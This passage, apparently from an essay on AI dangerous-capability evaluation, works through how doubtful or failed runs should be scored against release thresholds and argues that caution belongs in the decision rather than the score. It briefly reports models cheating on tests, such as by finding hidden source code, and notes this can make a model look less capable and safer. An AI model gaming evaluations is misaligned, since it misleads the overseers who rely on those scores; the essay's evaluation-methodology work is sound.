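In the 100-task example, the model has 48 successes, so it reaches a threshold of 50% if at least two of the 20 failed runs would have succeeded. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of two or more successes would be 26%, and the developer should restrict the model even though its zero-filled score of 48% is below the threshold. Release would be justified only if the chance for each run were below about 2.5%.

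To reach the 60% threshold, at least 12 of the 20 runs would have to succeed. If each had a 30% chance, the probability of that would be 0.5%, so the developer could release the model even though a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. Counting all the failed runs as successes would raise the score to 68%, and the developer would restrict the model.

The developer also has to allow for uncertainty about how often the failed runs would have succeeded. If there is a one-in-four chance that the rate is 60% rather than 30%, the probability of reaching the threshold rises to about 15%, and restriction becomes the better choice again.

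### Should the asymmetry set the score?

Some evaluators might prefer to build the asymmetry into the scoring rule, for example by giving credit for every doubtful failure in a test for dangerous abilities. METR's 2024 guidelines partly did this by barring evaluators from using exclusions and reruns to lower the total score. Under such a scoring rule, a developer can't argue for a lenient treatment after seeing the results, and it has a reason to repair broken runs, as it does under the minimax-regret rule. A cautious score also keeps its safety margin when people repeat it without the explanation.

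But the same score often serves several purposes. A customer comparing products has no reason to credit failed runs, while someone forecasting AI progress needs estimates that are neither too high nor too low. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon doubled if cheating counts as failure, but grew more than twentyfold if it counts as success. Neither rule is neutral, and a forecaster who didn't know which one applied could badly misjudge the pace of progress.

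A safety margin in the score can also duplicate one in the threshold. If a company believes that a model becomes dangerous at 60% and sets its limit at 50% to be safe, an evaluator who counts doubtful runs as successes adds a second margin without knowing about the first. Two evaluators with different views on how harmful it is to miss a dangerous capability would also publish different scores for identical runs, and readers couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the model or about the harm.

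A ranking should give no credit for cheating, since otherwise the model that exploits the most tests could come first. But in a safety test, the same rule makes a model that cheats look less capable and therefore safer, even though cheating, for example by finding hidden source code, may take considerable skill.

For these reasons, the asymmetry should usually be accounted for in the decision rather than in the score. The evaluator can report an estimate and a range, and the people responsible for the decision can state how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol takes a similar approach, giving three estimates and a separate judgement of risk. A cautious scoring rule still makes sense for a quick check before any repairs, where a false alarm leads only to some reruns.
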